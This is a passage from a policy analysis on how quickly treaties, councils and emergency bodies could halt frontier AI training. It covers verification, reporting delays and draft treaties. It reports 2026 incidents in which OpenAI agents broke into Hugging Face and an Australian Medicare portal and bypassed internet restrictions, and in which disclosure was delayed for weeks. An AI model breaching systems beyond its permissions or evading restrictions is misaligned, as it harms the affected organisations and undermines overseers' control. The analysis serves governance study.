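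The parties' meeting in London in June 1990 shows how much time this saves. One adjustment replaced a planned 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, with a complete phase-out by 2000. It took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months after the meeting. The parties also adopted an amendment in London that added new chemicals to the list. Unlike an adjustment, an amendment needs ratification, so this one did not enter into force until 10 August 1992, 25 months after the meeting, and then only for the states that had ratified it.

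Shipping has a slower procedure that is still much quicker than ratification. Governments set safety rules for ships through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency. Under the safety convention of 1960, two-thirds of the parties had to actively accept an amendment before it could enter into force. Governments voted to adopt amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none entered into force because too few governments completed the paperwork to accept them.

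The 1974 version of the convention therefore introduced tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. A two-thirds majority of those voting adopts an amendment, and the parties then have normally two years, and never less than one, to object. The amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors have at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends, except for states that objected. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt security rules for ships and ports in December 2002. The rules took effect on 1 July 2004, almost three years after the attacks.

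States could adjust a compute threshold through either the Montreal procedure or the shipping procedure. The first takes at least 12 months from proposal to effect, and the second at least 24. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimate it does now, a new threshold would be four times too high by the time it took effect under the Montreal procedure and 16 times too high under the shipping procedure. If efficiency doubled every three months, the factors would be 16 and 256.

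An AI treaty could set shorter periods. Chemical plants and shipowners need time to replace equipment, whereas a developer that has not started a training run could comply with a lower threshold almost at once. A week for objections might be enough if governments kept the necessary experts on call. The right to opt out would be more dangerous in an AI treaty than in shipping, because a single objection from the United States or China could exempt a large share of the world's frontier training. If a blocking rule counted computing capacity the way shipping's counts tonnage, the United States could block any change alone, because it hosts most of the world's AI supercomputers.

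### Ruling on a single case

The UN Security Council shows how fast states can act when the treaty, the members and the voting rule are already in place. Iraq invaded Kuwait early on 2 August 1990. The Council condemned the invasion and demanded immediate withdrawal that day, by 14 votes to none, with Yemen not taking part. Four days later it imposed a trade embargo. The UN Charter requires the Council's 15 members to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so nobody had to travel or negotiate over whether to meet. Diplomats needed only instructions, a text and nine votes, with no permanent member voting against.

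Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day, eleven members of the UN Security Council voted for a draft resolution deploring the invasion, but Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, condemned the invasion on 2 March in a non-binding resolution that passed by 141 votes to 5. In December 2023, the United States vetoed a Security Council draft demanding a humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza, which 13 of the 15 members supported.

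In 1990 no permanent member of the Security Council was willing to protect Iraq. The Council would probably vote within a day on an order to halt a training run in California or Beijing but fail to adopt it, as happened with the draft resolution on Ukraine.

### Whether procedure or disagreement causes the delay

"Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador at the Geneva weapons talks, who added that diplomats are very slow (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Better procedures could solve much of the problem if slow diplomats are the cause, but if governments are slow because they want different things, a vote held sooner would still fail.

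Disagreement can explain why some of the cases had different results even though they followed the same procedure. The IAEA's 94 delegations adopted the notification convention by consensus five months after Chernobyl. The weapons convention's parties also work by consensus, but they have failed for twelve years to open negotiations on a binding treaty. The Security Council applied the same rules to Kuwait and Ukraine, with different results.

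But procedure also matters when the disagreement is the same. In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to a Red Cross statement reported by Anews. A month later the same demand failed in Geneva, where every party had to agree. The London meeting of 1990 is an even clearer comparison because the same governments adopted both texts together, and the one that needed ratification took three times as long to enter into force.

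Procedure sets a minimum time for a decision, and disagreement largely determines how much longer it takes. The Chernobyl case suggests how long that minimum is for a treaty. Nobody seriously opposed a convention, yet two months passed between the decision to draft one and the first day of drafting. The pandemic annex talks also have gaps between meetings. Negotiators met for a week in September 2026 and planned an informal week in October and a two-week session in November, which makes four weeks of meetings in nine. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the campaign group Third World Network, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

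Opponents can also use procedure to obstruct decisions. In Geneva, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates then spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words. Majority voting would prevent this kind of obstruction, but governments often insist on consensus because they expect to be outvoted, and some would leave, or never join, a body that could overrule them. Because these few cases were chosen for their contrasts, they cannot show how long a typical treaty takes or what share of its delay comes from each cause.

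### Vetoes and small councils

The more members can veto a proposal, the less likely it is to pass. Suppose each of n members would accept a proposal with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is then p^n. If p is 99%, two members agree 98% of the time and five agree 95% of the time, but all 128 parties to the weapons convention agree only 28% of the time. If p falls to 95%, the chances are 90%, 77% and about 0.1%.

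Real governments do not decide independently. Small states often follow their allies, and few of them will block something popular on their own. Negotiators also respond to objections by changing the text, so many vetoes may lead to a weak agreement instead of none. In Geneva the main obstacle was a few large arms producers. Removing the vetoes of a hundred other states would have made the talks less fragile but left that obstacle in place.

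A small council mostly saves time on instructions and bargaining, because fewer governments have to respond and fewer demands have to fit into one text. Under the UN Charter, members made the Security Council responsible for peace "to ensure prompt and effective action". But a small council has less legitimacy. The Security Council's decisions bind 178 states that have no vote in them. If a few powers formed an AI council, most countries would have no say in its decisions, even though they would bear the risks of a dangerous model and might lose access to services during a halt. They might then be less willing to share information or to turn away a company that wanted to move its training to their territory.

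A treaty's coverage depends on which countries join it. Campaigners against landmines avoided the consensus rule by working with willing governments outside the UN's disarmament bodies. These governments signed a treaty in December 1997, 14 months after an open invitation in October 1996, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Some observers now recommend the same route for autonomous weapons. Diplomats warned in 2021, Anews reported, that a ban would be of little use if the countries that agreed to it did not make such weapons.

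A council of the United States and China would cover most of the training runs that matter, at least until companies trained their largest models elsewhere, and would need instructions from only two governments. But each member would be ruling on its own companies and could block the other. Neither has shown much interest in joint restraint. Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* reports that both declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026.

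In 1986 the IAEA used both a small body and its full membership. Its board, a small part of the membership, ordered the drafting of a text within 25 days of the Chernobyl accident, and the full conference then approved it. Halting a training run would require the reverse order, with all members agreeing to the powers beforehand and a small body using them.

### Preparing a treaty for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) that conflicting interests block international AI rules and that better-designed summits will not help. The United States can regulate its own companies if it wants to and sees no reason to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential models and training processes. A serious crisis might change these calculations, such as a freeze in financial markets after a chain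 of AI failures, or a company losing control of a system. They argue that such events "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes" and make cooperation look necessary.

They point to Chernobyl and to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new international rules for banks. Their case studies suggest that governments respond best when they can build on existing institutions, experts and monitoring, though they do not claim that crises reliably lead to good rules. They therefore want governments to prepare modular "off-the-shelf" treaties that define unacceptable risks in advance. National AI safety institutes would get formal emergency powers, under conditions also set in advance, and engineers would build ways to shut models down.

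The nuclear dates allow a rough estimate of how much time a prepared text could save. If IAEA members had already had a finished text in April 1986, they could have skipped the 61 days before the experts met and the 25 days of drafting, and the convention might have been in force after 98 days instead of 184. If AI research starts at three times its ordinary pace and that pace doubles every three months, companies would make about 14 months of ordinary progress before such a treaty took effect, instead of about 39. Fourteen months of progress is still a lot, and the treaty would only have created a body that could then start to consider its first case.

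However, under a fast feedback loop the crisis may come too late. AI companies might keep improving their models throughout the negotiations, whereas the world's other reactors did not become more powerful while diplomats met in Vienna. An accident serious enough to persuade the US and Chinese governments to act might involve a system that nobody could contain any more. Smaller incidents happen earlier but may not change enough minds. For example, the AI security incidents of 2026 did not end the US government's opposition to international control. The dangerous change might also happen inside a company, with no public event.

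The strength of this objection depends on how fast the loop runs and which harms appear first. In the slower scenario from Hinton's group, a repeat of the 184 days would allow about nine months of progress. A large cyberattack early in such a period could still leave time for a treaty. If the loop were faster, or if loss of control were the first serious harm, states would need to create the powers before a crisis, without proof that they needed them.

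Policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks multilateral decisions almost certainly will not keep pace. He agrees with Wilkinson and colleagues that the great powers lack incentives, and he doubts that other countries have the leverage or expertise to change this. He also expects governments' views of AI to shift several times during any long negotiation, and says each shift can undo earlier compromises. The EU's AI Act, for example, started as technical market regulation. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the specialists, reopened questions the specialists had settled, and nearly let the law fail.

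If Leicht is right, faster AI progress would also make decisions take longer, because governments would have to rethink their positions more often before reaching agreement. The calculations above assume that the speed of AI progress doesn't affect the decision delay, so they could be too optimistic about long negotiations. His argument applies much less to a vote under an existing treaty, which can finish before any government changes its position.

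Leicht expects agreements to come from late-night summits held after something has gone wrong, led by heads of government with hastily assembled advisers. He thinks the 2015 Iran nuclear deal may be the most useful example of how such agreements could go. It dealt with one risk from one country, and China and Russia supported it, but it did not last. He wants researchers to have short, modular proposals ready, written in the language of security or labour policy, so that tired politicians can adopt parts of them. He also wants likely mediators such as Switzerland, Qatar and India to understand AI better before they are needed. He warns that leaders acting in haste can do lasting damage, as they did at Versailles in 1919.

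His view that agreement before a crisis is nearly impossible seems too strong when applied to modest texts. American and Soviet experts worked together on the nuclear guidelines in 1984, during the Cold War and two years before Chernobyl. But the guidelines were voluntary, and the Soviet government kept silent for nearly three days after the accident. The head of its delegation in Vienna said that officials had not understood how large the accident was or that the contamination would cross the border.

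## Delays before and after the vote: finding out and enforcing

In 2026 OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell the Australian government that one of its AI agents had broken into a public health portal, far longer than the Soviet Union stayed silent after Chernobyl. Even an international body able to vote within an hour could not have responded during those weeks, because it would not have known about the break-in. A quick vote also achieves little if a government or company carries out the order late.

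### From the event to a stopped computation

The decision delay begins with an event, such as a security breach or a model reaching a capability threshold. The developer has to detect it and report it to a government, which has to tell other states. Experts assess the evidence, and the multilateral body votes and issues an order. A national authority enforces the order against the company, whose engineers stop the computation. Most of these steps cannot start until the previous one is finished, so the delays largely add up.

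### How late the news arrived in 2026

Attackers were inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, from 11 to 13 July. The company disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, unaware of its own part in the attack. It started investigating a breach of its own systems on 19 July and connected the two on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. A government that read the disclosure on 16 July would not have known which company to order to stop.

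The Australian case took much longer. The agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme that the agency Services Australia runs. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

| Step | Date in Australia | Days since the step before |
|---|---|---|
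| Agent accesses the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | by 12 August | up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | at least 29 |
| Agency staff find the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Agency confirms the weakness and closes the portal | 15 September | 4 |
| Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute learn of it | 19 September | 4 |

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach, or 84 counted from 18 June, the date in California. It went to an address for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later, partly because Services Australia first checked the claim and rated the incident low-impact. Officials would probably have moved faster if patients' records had leaked.

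OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it better to share partial information early. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants investigators to find out why government systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Delays can be measured only for incidents that somebody eventually found, so the true average may be longer.

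In a fast software feedback loop, finding out late could matter more than voting slowly. Suppose again that research runs at three times its ordinary pace and that the pace doubles every three months. If a body took 92 days to find out, one day to vote and another to enforce its decision, it would act after research had made about 13.5 months' worth of progress at the ordinary pace. If it found out within three days but took a month to vote, it would act after less than four months' worth.

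Developers can shorten the first step by monitoring their systems as they run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after monitors pick up worrying activity, and estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the model activity it checks. Searching old records is slower and expensive. OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data, and it has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

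Reporting rules could shorten the next step, but the current ones have gaps. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, is a voluntary procedure for disclosing cases in which models depart from their intended goals or instructions. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). These are the cases an international body would most want to hear about quickly.

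The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that an incident on a German wiki did not fit either category cleanly. Australia is considering mandatory reports of AI-related security incidents. A legal duty to report would have helped shorten the 29 days or more that OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and said nothing, but not the weeks before it found out.

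None of these cases shows how long one government would take to tell another about an incident. Australian officials had reasons to be discreet. While they were still investigating, the security chief of Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A government whose leading company had caused an incident would have stronger reasons to wait, since an early report might embarrass the company or reveal its capabilities to a rival. The US-China incident channel could speed up such reports if the two governments agreed on what the reports had to include.

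### Finding out sooner

A rule could require developers to give notice before starting a run. With 30 days' notice, a body that needed 30 days to reach a decision could do so before the run began. The notice could state the number of chips, the planned FLOP and the purpose of the run, but even the developer would not yet know everything the finished model could do. Requiring notice of every run would be impractical, since OpenAI's search for past incidents covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The rule would therefore need a size limit, and small reinforcement learning runs might fall below it. Somebody would also have to catch developers that gave no notice.

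*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes sending inspectors into data centres to count chips and install cameras, which would show whether declared chips had left the building. Inspections could start almost as soon as governments agreed to them, because they need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, because a developer can spread one training run across several sites. A group of 5,000 chips might be too small to train a frontier model alone but large enough to contribute to training one.

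Counting chips does not show what they are computing, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre keep a register of its work and that inspectors check samples by running them again. If the checked work accounts for enough of the available chip time, too little remains for a forbidden run. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second in practice. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours, and a centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million in a 30-day month. Inspectors who had verified 50 million of them could rule out such a run at that site, since only 22 million would be left.

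But if software became four times as efficient, developers could train an equally capable model in about 17 million chip-hours, and the same inspection would no longer rule out such a run. Inspectors would have to verify a growing share of the work as the feedback loop sped up. Monthly accounts might also arrive after a short run had finished.

Instruments could report sooner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, sorts verification into six layers, some built into chips, some outside them and some based on personnel. Its methods include taps on a data centre's network and analog sensors that help estimate the amount of computation. A sensor on the power supply could register a large job within minutes. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would reveal the type of job if a state was trying to disguise it. Inspectors might do better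 if they could briefly examine the code and learn what undisguised workloads look like.

Another option is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data, while a model answering questions in text needs far less. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But automated AI researchers also work by producing text and code, so they could continue to design the next training run on chips that could not carry it out.

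A more ambitious option is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip to check the chip's activity or control which other chips it can work with. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the technical methods they examined need years of research before they can be used. States that waited for an alarming incident before paying for this work would have to rely mainly on inspectors and people inside the companies.

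Employees could reveal things that no sensor measures, such as an undeclared project or a manager's instruction to split a run to stay below a threshold. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and both methods have strong precedents. States could set them up without new hardware. But a warning may come on the first day or never, and an employee of a secret state project would take a much greater risk by speaking out than an engineer in California would. Automation could also weaken these methods, because fewer people would know what a company was doing once AI systems did most of the research.

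### Who would measure a trigger

A treaty could impose a restriction automatically once AI systems did a certain share of AI research, but somebody would have to measure that share. The evidence is in code, experiment records and agents' logs on the developers' servers. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model or builds a data centre, but not whether people or AI systems chose its experiments.

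The available figures therefore come from the developers and are not comparable. Nobody can convert Anthropic's automation index into OpenAI's figures on task length and spending, so a trigger of 50% on the index could not be applied to OpenAI. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development if it finds an unacceptable risk, but it would judge that itself.

Once a restriction depended on such a number, a company would have a reason to keep it low. Because Anthropic's index leaves out closely supervised work, a company could lower its score by having an employee briefly approve each task, without slowing the research much. Half-yearly reports could also come too late. The index rose from 1% to 26% in five months, so it could pass a trigger soon after one report and be far beyond it by the next.

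Outside auditors could check the records. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI agreed to that review, but a treaty would need auditors with a right of entry at every large developer. A trigger based on chips or FLOP would be easier to check, but it would miss the shift from experiments designed by people to experiments designed by AI, because both can run on the same chips.

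### How fast a company can stop

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 suggest that a company can quickly stop much of its work when it wants to. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That pause began in late July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI announced it on 18 August, after it had ended, though the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

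OpenAI stopped a training run on 20 September, the day an incident occurred, but later than it should have. The run did not halt automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity. Even so, the delay was much shorter than the weeks that passed before Australia heard about the Medicare breach.

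OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, as well as their evaluation and use with tools, and announced the pause on 25 September. It resumed training on 1 October, after what The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes as an 11-day pause. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood had said that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the weaknesses they had found. Another government that had stopped its own companies in return for this pause could have waited three weeks to learn that OpenAI was training again.

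The scope of a halt also matters. OpenAI later acknowledged that the first pause "did not halt all research". If AI systems did the research, they could still write code, study old results and plan the next run under a ban that covered only training. The September pause was closer to what would stop a feedback loop, because it also covered the use of the most capable models with tools.

### How fast a government can enforce an order

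On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It disagreed with the order, but announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was removing access for everyone because it saw no other way to comply. Enforcement took less than a day in a case where the government had already made its decision and had a law that applied to the company.

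The time the government spent assessing the evidence is unknown. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described only a narrow way around the model's safeguards. On 30 June the company announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, and access was due to return from the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). An international body would probably have to show its members more evidence before acting against one of their companies, which would take longer but might prevent some mistakes. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

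The order affected access to finished models rather than training. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls to keep frontier models from foreign nationals. A government might need a different law to halt training by its own citizens at home, and without one it could lose weeks or months in a legislature or the courts. Chips that required renewed permission to run could reduce this delay, because they would stop computing when the permission expired.

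### Whether a rival would stop too

The Fable 5 case gives little reason to expect the United States or China to carry out an order from an international body. The US government acted against a US company for its own reasons, and its order kept a valuable technology away from foreigners. A halt agreed with a rival would require it to give up an advantage and trust the rival to do the same. OpenAI also chose to make its pauses and decided when to end them. Except for OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run, the three halts each lasted less than three weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether a state would accept a six-month halt.

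International enforcement would matter less if all the leading developers were in one country. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if the United States kept its lead through export controls and strong protection of its models, it could control frontier development under domestic law, at least for a while. The speed of the Fable 5 order would then be encouraging, but such an order cannot bind developers in China.

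Scher and Thiergart also expect violations of an agreement to be covert and well funded, perhaps with training spread over many small sites. The longer a violation took to discover, the more a state could gain by cheating. Suppose two states agreed to stop, and one secretly continued at three times the ordinary pace. If inspectors found out after a month, the cheating state would have gained about three months of ordinary progress. If they took as long as Australia waited for its email, it would have gained about eight months. A government that expected this from its rival might refuse to stop.

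## Emergency powers delegated to an official or small body

States can save time in a crisis by doing most of the negotiating beforehand. A treaty can let an official or a small body act first and answer to the states afterwards, an arrangement called delegated emergency power. For example, the Director-General of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency after consulting a panel of experts, without a vote of the member states.

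Delegation shortens only the middle part of the delay, between learning of an event and deciding how to respond. If a body hears of an event within days but needs a month to vote, an official with power to act at once saves nearly the whole month. Delegation would save almost no time in a case like OpenAI's Medicare breach in Australia, where the news took twelve weeks to arrive.

The treaty has to settle who may act, what triggers the power to act, which measures the official may take, how long they last and who may overturn them. An official with broad powers can act quickly but is hard to control. One who may only lower one specified number, after a specified test gives a specified result, would alarm fewer governments but might have no power over a danger that took another form.

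The rule for overturning an emergency measure matters most when governments disagree. A treaty can make the measure lapse after some weeks unless the members approve it, in which case a deadlock ends it. Or the treaty can keep the measure in force until the members vote to end it, so that a deadlock leaves it in place. The measure starts on the same day under either rule.

### A draft agreement between the United States and China

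The fullest plan of this kind for AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth the size of today's largest runs. It also bans further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require supervision, and smaller ones need no permission. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because software improvements would otherwise make up for the limits on computation. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

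An Executive Council governs the agreement. The United States and China are its only members at first, though they can admit others, and it makes its own decisions by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body employs the specialists who track chips, review training code and monitor runs. The Council appoints the body's head, the Director-General, to a four-year term that can be renewed once, and can recall them early.

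If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the boundaries of restricted research, and the number of chips a site may hold before its owner must declare it. That number starts at the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each change lasts thirty days and then needs the Council's approval. The technical body can also pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. A pause lasts until the body considers it safe to continue.

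Scher and colleagues give an example of an event that would call for the thirty-day power. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. After another discovery of that size, the threshold of 10^22 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10^21 to cover equally capable models. That change would take at least a year under the Montreal Protocol's procedure, but the Director-General could make it the same day.

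### The vetoes

Each member of the Council can veto any decision of the technical body. If the body paused an American run, the US government could veto the pause and the run would continue. The draft sets no deadline for a veto and does not require the member to give reasons. It also leaves unclear whether a member could veto a thirty-day change on its first day. The emergency clause seems to guarantee the thirty days, but the general veto has no exception for emergencies. If the general veto takes precedence, either government could end an emergency change at any time.

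Even if the thirty days are safe, a tightened threshold lapses afterwards unless both governments approve it. Suppose the change mainly hurts American companies, so the United States has a 20% chance of approving it and China has a 90% chance. If they decide independently, the change survives 18% of the time. If the change instead stayed in force until both governments voted to end it, it would survive 92% of the time.

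A lapse would do less harm than these figures suggest. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would still need approval from inspectors of both countries, so the lapse would mainly lift restrictions on small runs, small clusters and some research. After the 7.2-fold improvement, for example, anyone with 16 H100s could train a model without permission in about a week, using 10^22 FLOP, that would previously have required 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues consider models trained with 10^22 FLOP harmless so far, and their outright ban starts a hundred times higher. One lapse would therefore use up part of this hundredfold safety margin. Three discoveries of the same size, with no lasting change to the threshold, would exhaust the margin by making each FLOP more than 370 times as effective.

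Without the vetoes, neither government would be likely to join, since an official could restrict its companies against its will. Scher and colleagues think no AI agreement can work without both governments. They also point out that consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it, but this protection covers only the limits the two governments accepted at the start. Any limit the Director-General adds in an emergency is much easier to lose, which is a good reason to set the original thresholds low.

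States could also reverse the expiry rule for some measures. It might be sensible to let new thresholds stand until both governments voted to end them, while pauses lapsed unless both renewed them. A lower threshold binds companies in both countries, so a government that kept one in force to hurt its rival would also restrain its own companies. A pause affects only one developer, so a rival government would have an incentive to prolong it.

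### An earlier draft without vetoes

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, online with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It contains the same thirty-day power and the same power to pause a run, but gives both to an International Superintelligence Agency with a much larger council.

| | Draft published with the book | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
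|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others |
| Keeping a thirty-day change in force | Majority vote if there is no consensus after 24 hours | Both members |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Majority vote | Both members |
| Recalling the Director-General | Two-thirds majority | Both members |
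| Veto over the technical body | None | Each member |

Under the book's draft, the council would probably decide within a day or two whether to keep a lower threshold. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes would be enough at a thinly attended meeting, even if the United States and China both voted against. But those two governments control most of the companies that the threshold restricts, and they could ignore the result or leave. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by not letting them be outvoted, so it risks producing no decision.

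The book's draft also has the advantage that a majority can send inspectors to a suspected site. The host country must grant access within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues propose the same deadline but require consensus in the Council, so the United States could block an inspection in Texas, and China could block one in Guizhou.

### How the EU closed a bank overnight

The European Union has delegated a comparable power over failing banks. After governments spent billions of euros on rescues in the 2008 financial crisis, the EU created the Single Resolution Board. This agency can take control of a large bank that is about to fail and sell or restructure it outside ordinary insolvency. The procedure is called resolution.

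In 2017 the law allowed very little time for political control. Under *Article 18* of the resolution regulation, as reproduced by Lexparency, the Board sends its scheme to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has 24 hours to endorse it or object. During the first 12 hours, the Commission can also ask the Council of the European Union, where national ministers sit, to reject the scheme as not in the public interest. The ministers decide by simple majority, so no single country can block the scheme. If the Commission objects to discretionary parts of the scheme, the Board has eight hours to change them. Because of the deadline, the ministers vote in writing and can use documents in a single language, according to the Council's *Decision 2016 228* (2016).

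The Board first used these powers on Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that customers were leaving. Most of the dates below come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024). The time the Commission received the scheme comes from the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017).

| Step | Date and time |
|---|---|
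| Board adopts a resolution plan for the bank | 5 December 2016 |
| Bank's liquidity falls below the legal minimum | 12 May 2017 |
| Board hires the auditor Deloitte to value the bank | 23 May |
| Board tells the Spanish authority to look for a buyer | 3 June |
| European Central Bank finds the bank failing or likely to fail | 6 June |
| Banco Santander offers one euro | 7 June, 3:12 a.m. |
| Commission receives the Board's scheme | 7 June, 5:13 a.m. |

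MLex's *Banco Popular Español sold to Santander under EC-approved resolution plan* (2017) reported the Commission's approval at 8:42 a.m. Brussels time, so the Commission had used less than three and a half of its 24 hours. The Single Resolution Board (2017) announced that day that the sale took effect immediately and used no public money.

The authorities had 26 days between Banco Popular's breach of the liquidity minimum and its overnight sale, and the European Central Bank already supervised the bank directly. FROB, the Spanish resolution authority, said that earlier work had made the sale possible. The December 2016 plan was less useful in one respect, because its preferred strategy was to make the bank's creditors absorb the losses and the Board chose a sale instead. An AI body would likewise benefit more from standing access to a company's data than from a detailed plan for one kind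 of emergency.

The case shows that states can hand a decision worth billions to a small body and get an answer within hours. It is weaker evidence that they would do so for AI. Spain had already accepted EU law and the authority of EU courts. Banco Popular's own directors concluded on 6 June that the bank was likely to fail, whereas an AI company would probably insist that its run was safe.

The Board also has less independent power than the timetable suggests. According to Chambers' *No standing without direct legal effect*, its scheme becomes binding only when the Commission endorses it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025) therefore treats the scheme as a preparatory act that nobody can challenge in court. This division follows from EU law, which reserves policy choices for the EU's political institutions and limits what they can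 delegate to agencies. The Commission must actively endorse a scheme, while the ministers can let it go ahead by not responding.

A similar deadline would improve the draft by Scher and colleagues. The US and Chinese governments could keep their vetoes but have only 24 hours to use them, with written reasons. A determined government could still protect its own companies, but it could not leave everyone uncertain for weeks, and its refusal would be on record.

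### The European Commission's powers over AI models

Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do all this without a vote by the member states.

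These powers apply much more to market access than to training. The Act excludes research and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, and none of its provisions allows the Commission to halt a training run. If a company used a new model only internally, to design the next one, the model could stay outside the Act. The Commission's power to require a reduction of risk might allow it to demand changes in the further training of a model that Europeans already use, but this would be an ambitious reading of that power.

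The Act could still help the Commission learn of a large training run before it ends, if the company intends the model for the European market. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training computation passes 10^25 FLOP, or once they know that it will. The threat of losing the European market could also influence what companies train, but a company racing to automate its research might accept a delay in sales there.

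### Abuse, capture and legitimacy

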